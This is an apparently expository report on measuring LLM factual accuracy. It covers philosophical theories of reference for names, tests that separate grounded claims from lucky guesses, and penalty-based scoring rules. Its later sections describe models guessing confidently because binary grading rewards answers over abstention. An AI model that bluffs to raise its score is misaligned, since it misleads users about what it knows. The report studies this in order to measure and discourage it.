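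Grading against the person asked about suits the user, who wanted to know about the designer. It works only if the grader knows whom the user meant, and the user's words may be misleading. In a 1966 paper, the philosopher Keith Donnellan imagined someone at a party asking who "the man drinking a martini" is, when his glass contains water. The question is still about that man. Similarly, a user who wrongly calls Ekdahl "the designer from Uppsala" can still be asking about the designer from Gothenburg.

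The best-fit rule is useful when nobody recorded whom the user had in mind, but it resolves every ambiguity in the model's favor. If the aim is to measure how misleading a text is, the reader's understanding matters most, though readers may disagree. Two annotators who checked a small sample agreed on how many individuals a text described for 90–100% of the texts, but people can agree that a text describes one person and still disagree about which real person it is.

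Using the training text to decide whom a claim is about has two problems, though it seems natural because we also look there for the claim's grounds. If each claim is about the person its source text describes, a biography that mixes facts about three people gets a perfect score. Testers can also rarely trace a claim to its source.

Using the training text in this way would also hide some accidentally true claims. In the earlier example, an encyclopedia gave the birthplace of the designer's cousin, who has the same name. "Karin Ekdahl was born in Sweden" is true by accident if it is about the designer, but the encyclopedia supports it if it is about the cousin. To find accidentally true claims, a tester therefore has to use other evidence to decide whom a claim is about before asking where it came from.

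### Descriptions and chains of use

The best-fit rule resembles an old theory of names. The philosophical essay *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* explains that Gottlob Frege and later John Searle held that people refer to someone by associating a name with a description. In Searle's version, "Aristotle" refers to whoever fits enough of a weighted set of descriptions, such as "taught Alexander" and "came from Stagira". D-FActScore's linking step works much like Searle's version, but it gives every claim equal weight and considers only people whose pages came up in the search.

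In *Naming and Necessity*, a series of lectures from 1970, Saul Kripke objected that people can refer to someone they can't describe. Many people know only that Cicero was a Roman orator, which is true of other people too, but they still refer to Cicero. Some believe that Einstein invented the atomic bomb. They are wrong about Einstein rather than right about whoever did invent it.

Donnellan made a similar point about Thales, whom we know mainly as the philosopher who held that everything is water. Suppose the stories about him go back to a well-digger who held no such view, and that a hermit nobody had heard of held it. The description fits the hermit, but Donnellan argued that we have been talking about the well-digger.

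In Kripke's alternative account, someone gives a person a name, others learn it from the namer, and later speakers refer to that person because a chain of use leads back to the naming. Each speaker must also intend to use the name as the previous one did. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor when they call the pet by it.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this to a student, Luke, whose only information about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano is a sentence wrongly crediting him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. If Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. A grader who always chose the person who best fitted the description would take Luke to mean Gödel and mark his claim true. In practice, graders also look at the name,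 so this risk is mostly limited to people who share a name.

The chain alone doesn't always give the right answer either. Gareth Evans pointed out that "Madagascar" once referred to part of the African mainland, and that Marco Polo mistakenly applied it to the island. The chain goes back to the mainland, but the name now refers to the island. Evans concluded that a name refers to the main source of the information that people associate with it. This differs from best fit, because information can come from a person without being true of them.

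### A life that fits someone by coincidence

Kripke applied the same reasoning to fiction. Suppose historians discovered that a Victorian detective, unknown to Arthur Conan Doyle, had done everything Sherlock Holmes does in the stories. This wouldn't show that Conan Doyle had been writing about him. David Lewis agreed in *Truth in Fiction* (1978), arguing that even if the whole plot had happened somewhere by coincidence, the name in the stories wouldn't refer to the man who had lived it.

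Suppose a user asks a model to make up a Swedish weaver. The model writes that Elin Sandvall was born in Borås in 1908, learned to weave from an aunt and opened a workshop in Duluth. All of this is true of a real Elin Sandvall, but nothing in the model's training text mentions her. On Kripke's and Lewis's reasoning, the story isn't about her, but a best-fit grader who found a record of her life would give it full marks.

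The case changes if the real woman's granddaughter asks who Elin Sandvall was and the model produces the same text as an answer. Because the answer takes the name from her question, where it refers to her grandmother, the claims are about her grandmother. They are true, but the model had no grounds for them, so they are accidentally true. In the made-up story, the same sentences weren't claims about the grandmother.

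Benchmarks that ask about invented things, such as the one by Bang and colleagues, rely on this distinction. A confident answer about an invented person doesn't become correct because it happens to match a real one. But a real person with the same name creates a problem for the test, because a model that had learned about that person could reasonably describe them.

### Do a model's words refer to anyone?

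The report so far assumes that a model's words can be about someone. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny this. They argue that what words mean on a particular occasion depends on the speaker's intentions, especially when a word has several meanings, and that language models lack the necessary intentions. A model's sentence that appears to be about Ekdahl would then be meaningless, like marks that ants happen to leave in sand, even if people could read it as a sentence.

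Mandelkern and Linzen also discuss the ants, but think that models may be more like Luke. Luke refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano, and the uses of the name in a model's training text go back to Peano too. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some minimal intention to follow the community's usage may also be necessary. They leave open whether models can have this intention, but warn against holding models to a higher standard than young children.

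Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, ask how much they can explain about language models without attributing intentions to them. If a page about Shakespeare falls into a photocopier by accident, the copy still refers to Shakespeare. They call this *derivative reference*. The copied words refer to him because a causal chain connects them to an author who used them to refer to him.

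Models also write new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald consider a program that copies single words at random from a collection of texts. If it happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", each word would keep its meaning, but they judge that the sentence as a whole would be a fluke and mean nothing. They contrast this with a program that replaces the name in the same sentence with "Barack Obama". The new sentence is false but meaningful, because the program preserved the structure of the original.

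They argue that language models preserve something similar, namely *intelligibility*. A model trained on understandable text produces understandable text, but would produce gibberish if it were trained on gibberish. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that this isn't sensitivity to meaning, because training would have produced exactly the same model if people had used the same word patterns with completely different meanings.

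Derivative reference applies well to the granddaughter's question. Lederman and Mahowald count the user's prompt as part of the text from which a model's words can inherit reference, so "Elin Sandvall" in the answer can refer to the grandmother even if the name never appeared in training.

But copying can't account for every name. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person and give true facts about them. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. This sounds like Maximilien Robespierre. But presumably no text in the training data calls him Marion Starlight, so GPT-4 can't have copied the name's reference from there. Lederman and Mahowald call this the *novel reference problem*.

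Someone could reply that the information came from texts about Robespierre even though the name didn't. That reply wouldn't cover Lederman and Mahowald's other example, in which a model draws a new picture out of text characters, makes up names for its parts and then describes it. No earlier text was about those parts, because they didn't exist before. Lederman and Mahowald expected models to be able to do this but hadn't tested it systematically.

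They consider four groups of people whose intentions might give the new name its referent:

- *People who rate outputs in training.* Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that models can refer because of two things: their training text connects them to the world through other people's testimony, and raters reward them for truthful answers, which gives them the function of describing the world correctly. Lederman and Mahowald reply that models without this later training also produce text that seems meaningful.
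- *Developers.* A precise thermometer can report a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, because its makers meant its readings to stand for temperatures. But suppose one team builds a model as a chatbot and another builds the same model to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the chatbot's words meant anything.
- *Users.* A user may intend "Marion Starlight" to refer to whoever the description fits. But a program could generate the same prompt at random, with no user involved, and the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
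- *Readers.* Perhaps the name refers to Robespierre because readers would understand it that way. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising option. Their worry is that readers would understand a sentence blown into the sand by the wind equally well, although it means nothing.

Most of these replies depend on intuitions about strange cases, and someone could deny that the answer to a random prompt refers to anyone. Lederman and Mahowald acknowledge that one could also deny that the name "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone. They suggest a simpler explanation, that the model intends the name to stand for Robespierre. Some philosophers hold that a system has intentions if attributing them explains its behavior well. Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone who finds this view even somewhat plausible should treat such cases as some evidence that models have intentions.

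A grader would find Marion Starlight difficult for a more ordinary reason. Louis Antoine de Saint-Just served on the Committee of Public Safety with Robespierre and was executed with him. If the description had contained a detail true only of Saint-Just, the grader would have had to decide whether it was an error about Robespierre or a clue to a different answer. The user's question wouldn't have helped, because it let the model choose anyone.

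Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Making AI Intelligible*, offer a theory that could sometimes settle such cases. Building on Evans, they propose that a system can refer to the dominant source of a body of information it received in training, even if some of that information is wrong. If most of a Dick Hanley biography came from texts about the swimmer, the whole biography would be about him, and the coach's year of death would be an error. This avoids giving each claim its own referent. But it gives no answer for the three Karin Ekdahls, because each supplied one claim and so none is dominant.

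Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that shared names are a problem even when one source dominates. If most of the training text about people called Muhammad concerned a famous boxer, a system telling another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. They base this partly on the claim that a model represents a name the same way wherever it appears. That is true of the input, but Coelho Mollo and Millière explain that models then form representations that depend on the context.

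The objection also leaves out records outside the model. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* describes a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account and receive bank messages addressed to "SAMUEL". Each message is about whichever of them filled out the form that led to it. Similarly, a credit-score message would be about the customer whose account it came from, no matter how famous the boxer is.

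### What a benchmark can settle by convention

A benchmark can work even if none of these theories is right. Testers can decide in advance which person each question is about, record that person's encyclopedia page, and include enough detail in the prompt to identify them, as in "Karin Ekdahl, the textile designer". The grader then checks the answer only against facts about the designer. The Ekdahl answer scored 25% under this rule, which gives a model the fewest chances to get credit for being right about somebody else.

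Even someone who thinks that models' outputs are meaningless can accept such a convention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that readers give these outputs an *ersatz meaning* by pretending that a competent speaker wrote them, and that readers can learn things this way. A benchmark can grade the ersatz meaning. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye also advise readers to choose the interpretation they stand to learn most from. That is poor advice for a tester, because if a grader always looks for a reading on which the answer is true, the score will hide errors and lucky guesses.

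Some prompts, such as those in AmbigBio, are deliberately ambiguous and need another convention. An answer that gives two namesakes separate biographies is more helpful than an answer that covers only one of them without comment. For these prompts, the grader can group the claims as a reader would and check each group against one person. If the answer identifies the person, the grader should use that person's page even if another page fits better. Reporting the ordinary FActScore alongside this score shows how much of a model's apparent precision comes from mixing people up.

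When a model writes fiction, the grader can leave its claims out of the score, even if they happen to match real people. When a question asks about an invented person, testers can search for real people with that name before using it, and then count every description the model presents as fact as an error.

These conventions are easiest to apply with Wikipedia, whose editors have already given each person a separate page. With other sources, the grader may have to work out whom each source is about, as well as whom the answer is about. Chiang and Lee give the example of a doctoral student with no Wikipedia page, whose name appears on a LinkedIn profile and several pages listing academic papers. Before using those pages to check a biography, the grader has to determine whether they all belong to the same person. If the grader can't tell, the fairest label for a claim that only one page supports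 is "undecidable".

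## Tests that separate grounded claims from lucky ones

Even a grader who knows whom a claim is about and has verified it can't tell from a single output whether the model had grounds for it. LAMA-UHN and PRISM dealt with this by looking for particular cues, such as revealing names, so they miss cues the researchers didn't think of. Without a list of cues, a tester can ask the question many times, vary facts that the model can't see, check whether the same claims are true of other people, or search the training text.

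### Repeating a question

Someone who guesses blindly among five options is right one time in five. The chance of being right ten times out of ten is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. So if a model gets a five-option question right ten times in a row, blind guessing is a very poor explanation.

Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025) built a scoring method on this idea in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*. They keep the question and the correct option the same and change the other options. Some versions shuffle the options, some replace a wrong option with "none of the above", and some pair the correct option with a single wrong one. A question with five options gets 26 versions. Without shuffling, a model that always chose option A would be right every time on about a fifth of the questions.

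They tested four models on 1,273 questions from US medical licensing exams:

| Model | Right on the original version | Right on every version | CoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 73% | 74% |
| MedLlama3 | 74% | 18% | 32% |
| BioMedical Llama3 | 73% | 31% | 42% |
| BioMistral | 38% | 11% | 28% |

MedLlama3 and BioMedical Llama3 look equally good on the original questions, but MedLlama3 is much less consistent. The last column is the score that Cavalin and colleagues propose, *Consistency-Rebalanced Accuracy*. If *M* is the accuracy on the original questions and *C* is the share of questions that the model gets right in every version, then

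CoRA = *M* × (1 − (*M* − *C*)).

This formula corrects for luck less than one might expect. A blind guesser among five options has *M* = 0.2 and *C*, the share of questions it gets right consistently, close to zero. Its CoRA is therefore about 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, almost as high as its accuracy. BioMistral's CoRA is also more than twice its *C*. *C* alone is the better measure for detecting blind guessing.

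Even *C* can understate or overstate what a model knows. A model may have learned a fact and still fail on "none of the above", so a failure doesn't prove it was guessing. The one-in-ten-million figure also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they aren't if something about the correct option, such as its length or style, gives it away in all 26 versions. Cavalin and colleagues mention an experiment in which models answered many multiple-choice questions after seeing only the options.

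### Measuring how much the answers vary

Open-ended answers are harder to compare than multiple-choice ones, because "Sweden" and "She was Swedish by birth" count as different strings but give the same answer. *Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, deals with this by comparing meanings. The tester samples several answers to one question and groups those that imply each other. If *p*(*c*) is the share of the probability that falls in group *c*, the semantic entropy is

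−Σ *p*(*c*) log *p*(*c*).

Suppose a tester asks a model ten times where Karin Ekdahl was born. If all ten answers mean Sweden, the entropy is zero, even if the wording differs. If the tester asks for the town and gets Gothenburg five times, Lund three times and Malmö twice, the entropy is about 1.03 with natural logarithms. High entropy suggests that the model is choosing among answers more or less arbitrarily.

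Farquhar and colleagues (2024, *Nature*) adapted the method to biographies, providing a template for later consistency tests of longer texts. They had GPT-4 write about 21 people and split the text into claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 generated several new answers to each question. If a biography says Karin Ekdahl was born in 1921, one question might be "In what year was Karin Ekdahl born?" Answers of 1921, 1918 and 1924 would give the claim a high entropy.

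The method needs no reference source, and it would flag an arbitrary guess of 1921 even if Ekdahl was born that year, so it is useful for finding lucky claims. But Farquhar and colleagues judged it by how well it picked out *false* claims, so a lucky true claim that it flagged would have counted as a false alarm. A researcher studying luck would need to examine the false alarms separately, since some may be lucky claims. Farquhar and colleagues also said that the method targets arbitrary errors and won't catch a model that keeps repeating a mistake from its training text.

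### Rewording the question

Paraphrasing a question tests whether a model's answer depends on the wording, whereas repeated sampling tests whether it depends on the random choice of tokens. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models paraphrased questions from four benchmarks, with sampling turned off so that only the wording varied. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and automatic filters removed those that were too close to the original or changed its meaning. Human annotators agreed with the filters on 92–98% of a sample.

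GPT-4.1 scored about the same on the original SimpleQA questions (38.3% correct) as it did on average across the different wordings (37.4%). But for 29.7% of the questions, its grade changed with the wording.

Faghih and colleagues therefore report two further scores. One is the share of questions the model gets right in *every* wording, which they treat as its reliable knowledge. The other is the share it gets right in *at least one* wording, which they treat as an approximate upper limit on what it has learned. They argue that a single correct answer is strong evidence of knowledge, because a model that writes its own answer has so many possible answers to choose from. A model that knew only that the capital of France is a city, for example, would have thousands of candidates.

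The argument works for that example, but its strength depends on how many answers the model finds plausible, which may be only a few. The table shows how often a model with no grounds for its answers would meet each standard in ten independent attempts.

| What the question asks for | Chance per attempt | Right every time | Right at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday | 1 in 365 | Practically never | 2.7% |
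| Month of birth | 1 in 12 | Practically never | 58% |
| One of five equally likely answers | 1 in 5 | 0.00001% | 89% |
| One of two equally likely answers | 1 in 2 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Suppose a model has learned the answers to 30% of the questions and gets each of those right at least once. If the questions are about birthdays, it will also guess 2.7% of the other 70% right at least once, which is about 1.9% of all the questions. About 94% of the questions with at least one correct answer are then ones it has learned. If each question instead has five plausible answers, the model gets about 62% of all the questions right at least once by luck, and the share it has learned falls to 32%.

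Real attempts are not independent, because a model that guesses will often give the same answer to several paraphrases, so at least one lucky correct answer in the set is less likely than the table suggests. But the argument still fails for questions about countries, native languages or professions, where one guess has a good chance of being right.

Faghih and colleagues also tried to recover hidden knowledge by having models paraphrase a question before answering it. Six of seven models then got more SimpleQA questions right. But while GPT-3.5's share of correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, its share of wrong ones rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. Only about one in ten of the additional answers was right, roughly the same rate as when Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to make its best guess. The change looks more like increased guessing than recovered knowledge. GPT-4.1 gives the method better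 support, since its correct answers rose by 2.4 percentage points and its wrong ones by only 0.2.

### Thirty paraphrases

The *at least one* standard also appears in Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, a study from October 2026. They used questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and SimpleQA, and tested two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. When a model failed to answer a question correctly, they asked it again in 30 paraphrases, with several different instructions and sampling settings, and then gave the question one of three labels:

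- *Semantic illusion*: at least one of the new answers was right, so the model could access the knowledge.
- *Confabulation*: every answer was wrong, and the model never expressed uncertainty.
- *Expressed uncertainty*: no answer was right, but the model said at least once that it wasn't sure or didn't know.

With ten paraphrases and no invitation to express uncertainty, 62% of the questions were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. When one of the instructions told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. Semantic illusions barely changed, at 64%. But the definitions guarantee that this category can't shrink when testers add more conditions, because one correct answer is enough to count the model as having the knowledge, even if it declined to answer 29 paraphrases and happened to be right on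 the thirtieth.

Kim and colleagues checked whether the paraphrases gave the answers away and found that, on average, the new wording made the correct answer hardly any more probable. They also found that the labels settled after about ten paraphrases. Neither result rules out luck, because a model can guess correctly without a hint. A model guessing among five answers would usually hit the right one within ten attempts, so its label would settle too.

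For the typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered only 17% of the paraphrases correctly and Llama 13%, or about five and four out of 30. Five correct answers would be overwhelming evidence of knowledge if the question asked for a birthday, but blind guessing would produce five on average if the question had six plausible answers. Weak memories would produce similar numbers, so the share of correct answers means little until the tester knows how often a model without grounds would give the same answer.

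One way to test whether correct answers are grounded would be to ask the same paraphrased questions about invented people. If the model outputs "Sweden" five times out of 30 for Karin Ekdahl and just as often for each of several invented designers, the five correct answers are no sign that it learned anything about her.

Kim and colleagues also apply the test only to wrong answers. If the model gets the original question right, they record no hallucination and don't test whether the answer was a guess.

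### Guesses that never change

All these tests assume that guesses vary, but many don't. A model that infers Ekdahl's birthplace from her name will probably say "Sweden" however the question is worded. All ten answers will then be correct, their semantic entropy will be zero, and the model will meet even the strictest standard in the paraphrase tests. But every version of the question contains the same name, so the ten answers repeat a single guess.

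PRISM collected consistent predictions about invented people, which shows that a model can answer consistently without knowing the answer. If one of these people, Hirashima Hideyoshi, had been a real Japanese man, a consistency test would have credited GPT-2 XL with knowing his citizenship.

A model can also be certain when it is wrong. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model had consistently answered correctly. They then put each question in a slightly different setting, such as a message in a childlike voice asking for help with a school project, and collected the new wrong answers. They measured the model's certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, that token's lead over the second most probable one, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between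 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain.

These confident errors also tended to recur on the same questions. Simhi and colleagues compared the questions on which Llama 3.1 8B made confident errors in two settings and found a 27% overlap (the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in either). Random sets of the same size, drawn from the model's errors, overlapped by less than 4%. When they used semantic entropy to measure certainty, the figures were 17% and 3%.

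This is good evidence that a model's certainty doesn't show that its answer rests on the relevant fact. It is only indirect evidence about lucky guesses, because Simhi and colleagues excluded questions whose answers the model didn't know. The 27% overlap also means that most confident errors in either setting did not recur in the other. The models were small, and the researchers chose settings likely to produce errors.

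Kim and colleagues found a related weakness in seven methods that use uncertainty to detect hallucinations. When a model could say "I don't know" but gave wrong answers to every paraphrase of a question, the methods missed 50.4% of the errors on average. A score that rewards abstention would not help in these cases either, unless the model had some sign that it was likely to be wrong.

Consistency tests are most useful for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays and the middle names of minor officials, because no cue leads the model to the same guess each time. When there is a strong cue, the tester has to use cases where the cue is the same but the fact is different.

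### Two hidden worlds

Bronder's August 2026 experiment used tables of five candidates with one missing field. In one kind of task, a candidate qualifies only if every field in its row is "yes". Suppose all of candidate A's fields are "yes", and so are all of candidate B's except one, which is missing. The model has to name the only candidate who qualifies, or answer that the table doesn't establish one.

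If B's missing field is "no", only A qualifies. If it is "yes", both qualify and the correct answer is "not established". The visible table is the same in both cases, so a model that names A without looking up the field can be right only by luck.

A small program tried every permitted value of the missing field and worked out the correct answer for each. If the correct answer varied but the model had still named a candidate, the program marked the model's answer as unsupported. This rule catches lucky answers and wrong ones equally well because it doesn't use the field's true value.

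In the 21 cases with an unsupported answer, 11 of them right by accident, the program then looked up the field for the model and let it answer again. The table shows the effect on all 64 tasks:

| | Before checking | After checking |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 54 of 64 | 64 of 64 |
| Answers with support | 43 of 64 | 64 of 64 |

The model corrected all 10 wrong answers and kept all 11 lucky ones, which the evidence now supported. Checking gave the model grounds for 21 answers that it hadn't had grounds for before, but only the 10 corrections raised its accuracy.

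The model might have improved simply because it had a second chance. To test this, Bronder gave it another turn without any useful information in the same 21 cases, and it didn't change a single answer. A larger experiment used 512 new responses, 33 of which contained an unsupported answer. Bronder replayed each of those 33 conversations with three different replies from the lookup tool:

| Reply from the tool | What the model did |
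|---|---|
| Evidence against its answer | Withdrew the answer in 33 of 33 cases |
| Evidence for its answer | Kept the answer in 33 of 33 cases |
| No information | Kept the answer in 33 of 33 cases |

The replies were identical except for one character, a code whose meaning changed from task to task. The model therefore couldn't have succeeded with a fixed rule such as withdrawing its answer whenever the code was A.

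The larger experiment also shows how repeating a task can fail to expose a lucky answer. Bronder ran each of 256 tasks twice with different random seeds. The model gave unsupported answers to 31 tasks, but for 29 of these it did so in only one of the two runs. In most runs, it looked up the missing field. If the field happens to favor A, a run that guesses "A" and a run that checks the field give the same answer, so someone comparing only the answers would miss the guess.

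The method applies only when the tester controls what the model can see, such as a supplied document, a database or a search tool. It can't test claims made from memory, because the tester can't hide something the model may already have learned. In another 32 cases, the visible table already contained enough evidence, and the procedure did no harm. But Bronder had deliberately supplied extra evidence in 30 of them, so they don't show how often such a program would require needless checks in ordinary use.

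### Checking the same claims against strangers

For claims a model makes from memory, a tester can estimate how many would have been true of somebody else. The method below is an illustration, not an established benchmark procedure, but its formula corrects for chance in the same way as Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between annotators. *When the Text Is Silent* used a simpler version, subtracting the results for invented names from those for real ones.

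Suppose a model's biography of the Swedish textile designer Ekdahl contains 20 claims, of which 14 are true, so its precision *p* is 70%. The tester replaces her name with those of five other Swedish textile designers of her generation and checks all 20 claims for each. If 40 of these 100 claims are true, the chance rate *b* is 40%.

If the model had grounds for a share *k* of its claims, the earlier formula for lucky guesses, with *b* as the success rate of a guess, gives

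*p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*b*, and therefore *k* = (*p* − *b*)/(1 − *b*).

Here that gives (0.7 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.5. The model had grounds for about ten of its claims and guessed the other ten, four of which were true by accident.

The choice of strangers determines what counts as luck. If the tester had picked five people at random from an encyclopedia, *b* might have been only 5%, and the corrected score would have been 68%. That would give the model credit for everything it could infer from Ekdahl's nationality and profession. If the prompt or her name already conveys these, other Swedish designers are the fairer comparison.

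The formula also makes several assumptions:

- Every claim for which the model had grounds is true. If it copied errors from a bad reference book, the corrected score will be too low.
- A guess is as likely to be true of Ekdahl as of the strangers.
- The reference source covers the strangers as well as it covers her. If their pages are shorter, fewer of the claims will find support, and *b* will be too low.
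- The claims that the model guessed are no more generic than the ones it knew.

The last assumption is the least realistic, because models are more likely to guess things that are true of many people. Suppose ten of the claims are stock details, such as training in Stockholm, that are true of 75% of the strangers, and the other ten are specific details that are true of only 5%. The average *b* is still 40%. If the model has learned all the specific facts and guessed all the stock ones, it should get 17.5 claims right on average, for a precision of 87.5%. The formula then gives a corrected score of 79%, although the model had grounds for only half of its claims.

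Correcting the two groups separately solves the problem in this example. The stock details score (0.75 − 0.75)/0.25 = 0 and the specific ones score (1 − 0.05)/0.95 = 1, for an average of 50%. In practice, the tester could group claims by type, with birthplaces in one group and prizes in another.

A single biography is too short for a reliable estimate. With ten guesses that each have a 40% chance of being true, luck alone would typically move the corrected score by about 13 points in either direction. The result is also an average, so it can show that about four true claims were lucky but can't identify them.

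### Searching the training text

It might seem simpler to look for each claim in the text from which the model learned. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, did this for errors. They collected about 150,000 outputs from 14 models on tasks that ranged from biographies to programming, then searched large text collections for the source of some of the false claims. They distinguished three types of error:

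- *Type A*: the training text contains the correct fact, but the model got it wrong anyway.
- *Type B*: the training text contains the false claim, or contains something that becomes false out of context.
- *Type C*: the training text contains neither.

The results varied widely by subject. When models wrote programs that relied on nonexistent software packages, the text collections contained 72% of the package names from Llama 3 70B (21 of 29) and 38% of those from OLMo (28 of 73). Some of these names belonged to a file in someone's own project or to a package for another programming language. When models described meetings between historical figures whose lives never overlapped, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, the two names rarely appeared in the same document.

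Ravichander and colleagues examined cases in which Llama models named the wrong university for a US senator, and found that the training text often contained a Wikipedia article with the correct information. Even when a senator's article is in the training text, a model may correctly say that he went to Yale because many senators did, rather than because it learned this from the article.

Of the models the researchers traced in this way, only OLMo's training data was public. For the Llama and GPT models, they had to search public collections that probably resemble parts of the training data.

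The summarization part of Ravichander and colleagues' study may include accidentally true claims, because they counted any statement that the source document didn't support as a hallucination, even if it was true. In a sample of 50 of these unsupported statements from OLMo, 46% added something from outside the document, often a date or time. For each addition specific enough to trace, they read ten relevant training documents and found no evidence for it. Ten documents is a small sample, though, and they didn't report how many of the additions were true.

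Since 2025, anyone has been able to run a similar search on some open models. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, takes an output from an OLMo model and finds long passages that match the training data word for word, usually within seconds. Its developers warn users not to treat the matching documents as the cause of the output or as evidence that it is true.

If OLMoTrace finds the sentence "Karin Ekdahl was born in Sweden" in the training data, the model had an opportunity to learn the claim. The match doesn't prove that the model learned it, that the sentence is about the designer and not her cousin, or that the writer was right. A match for "was born in Sweden" alone would show only that the phrase is common.

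If the tool finds nothing, the training data could still support the claim. Ekdahl's obituary might say that she "grew up in Gothenburg, where she was born", or it might be in Swedish. Ravichander and colleagues note that training text can also imply a fact without stating it. A failed search is good evidence of luck only if it covers all the training data and allows for other wordings, other languages and simple inferences.

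Testing whether a document influenced an answer requires changing the document. Ravichander and colleagues suggest studying how a model's errors depend on particular items in its training data. To test a true claim, a tester could delete Ekdahl's obituary and retrain the model. But the new model might still answer "Sweden" because of her name, even if the original model had relied on the obituary. A better test would be to change "Sweden" to "Finland" in every text that gives her birthplace. A model that learns the fact from those texts would then answer "Finland", while one that guesses from her name would still answer "Sweden". This test applies Bronder's pair of hidden worlds to memory. It would be very expensive with a large model, but researchers could try it with a small one, or with invented people whose biographies they add during later training.

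## Scoring rules that discourage guessing

Plain accuracy gives one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. If a model doesn't know Karin Ekdahl's birthday and picks a date at random, its expected score is 1/365, compared with zero for admitting that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing can always achieve a higher expected score than abstaining when a grader marks answers simply right or wrong and gives no credit for abstaining, because at least one possible answer must have some chance of being right.

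A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs *L* points and the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses *L* points, and abstaining scores 0. If *p* is the model's confidence that its answer is correct, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when *p* is above the *confidence threshold*, *L*/(1 + *L*). With *L* = 3 the threshold is 75%. At 60% confidence, answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain.

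| Error penalty *L* | Confidence threshold | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The idea is much older than language models. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow analyzed machines that could reject an unclear pattern instead of misreading it. The best policy is to reject a pattern whenever the probability of its most likely reading is below a threshold, which depends on the penalties for errors and rejections.

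Some exams for people have also penalized wrong answers, and OpenAI lists India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams and earlier versions of the American SAT as examples. The old SAT deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options, so answering raised a student's expected score only if the chance of being right was above 0.25/1.25 = 20%. A blind guess had exactly that chance, so it gained nothing on average. A student who could rule out one option still gained on average by guessing among the other four.

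### Telling the model the rules

Unlike students taking an exam, a language model usually isn't told how wrong answers are scored. Kalai and colleagues propose *open rubrics*, which state the scoring rule in the prompt. For example, the prompt can say that abstaining earns 75% credit, so the model should answer only if its confidence is above 75%. This is equivalent to an error penalty of 3, because subtracting 0.75 from every score and dividing by 0.25 changes the scores for a correct answer, an abstention and an error from 1, 0.75 and 0 to 1, 0 and −3.

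A February 2026 test of the idea on SimpleQA used four models at default settings to find out which scoring rules would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing false answers. Under this method, the model answers the question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains.

The table shows each model's average score without the method and then with it. Under the closed rubric, the prompt said nothing about scoring.

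| Model | Closed, *L* = 0 | Closed, *L* = 1 | Open, *L* = 0 | Open, *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy, and the method lowers it for every model. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the share of wrong answers, which fell from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro. Per 100 questions, the method removed about 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones, but accuracy reflects only the lost right answers. Deducting more than about half a point for each wrong answer would have given the model a higher score with the method than without it.

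With an open rubric, the method improved the scores of all four models at every penalty *L* that Kalai and colleagues tried (0, 1, 3 and 9). But abstaining would have been pointless at *L* = 0, so there they had the model pick the better of its two responses instead. Gemini 3 Pro's rise from 0.71 to 0.73 at that penalty therefore shows the benefit of choosing between two answers, not of abstaining.

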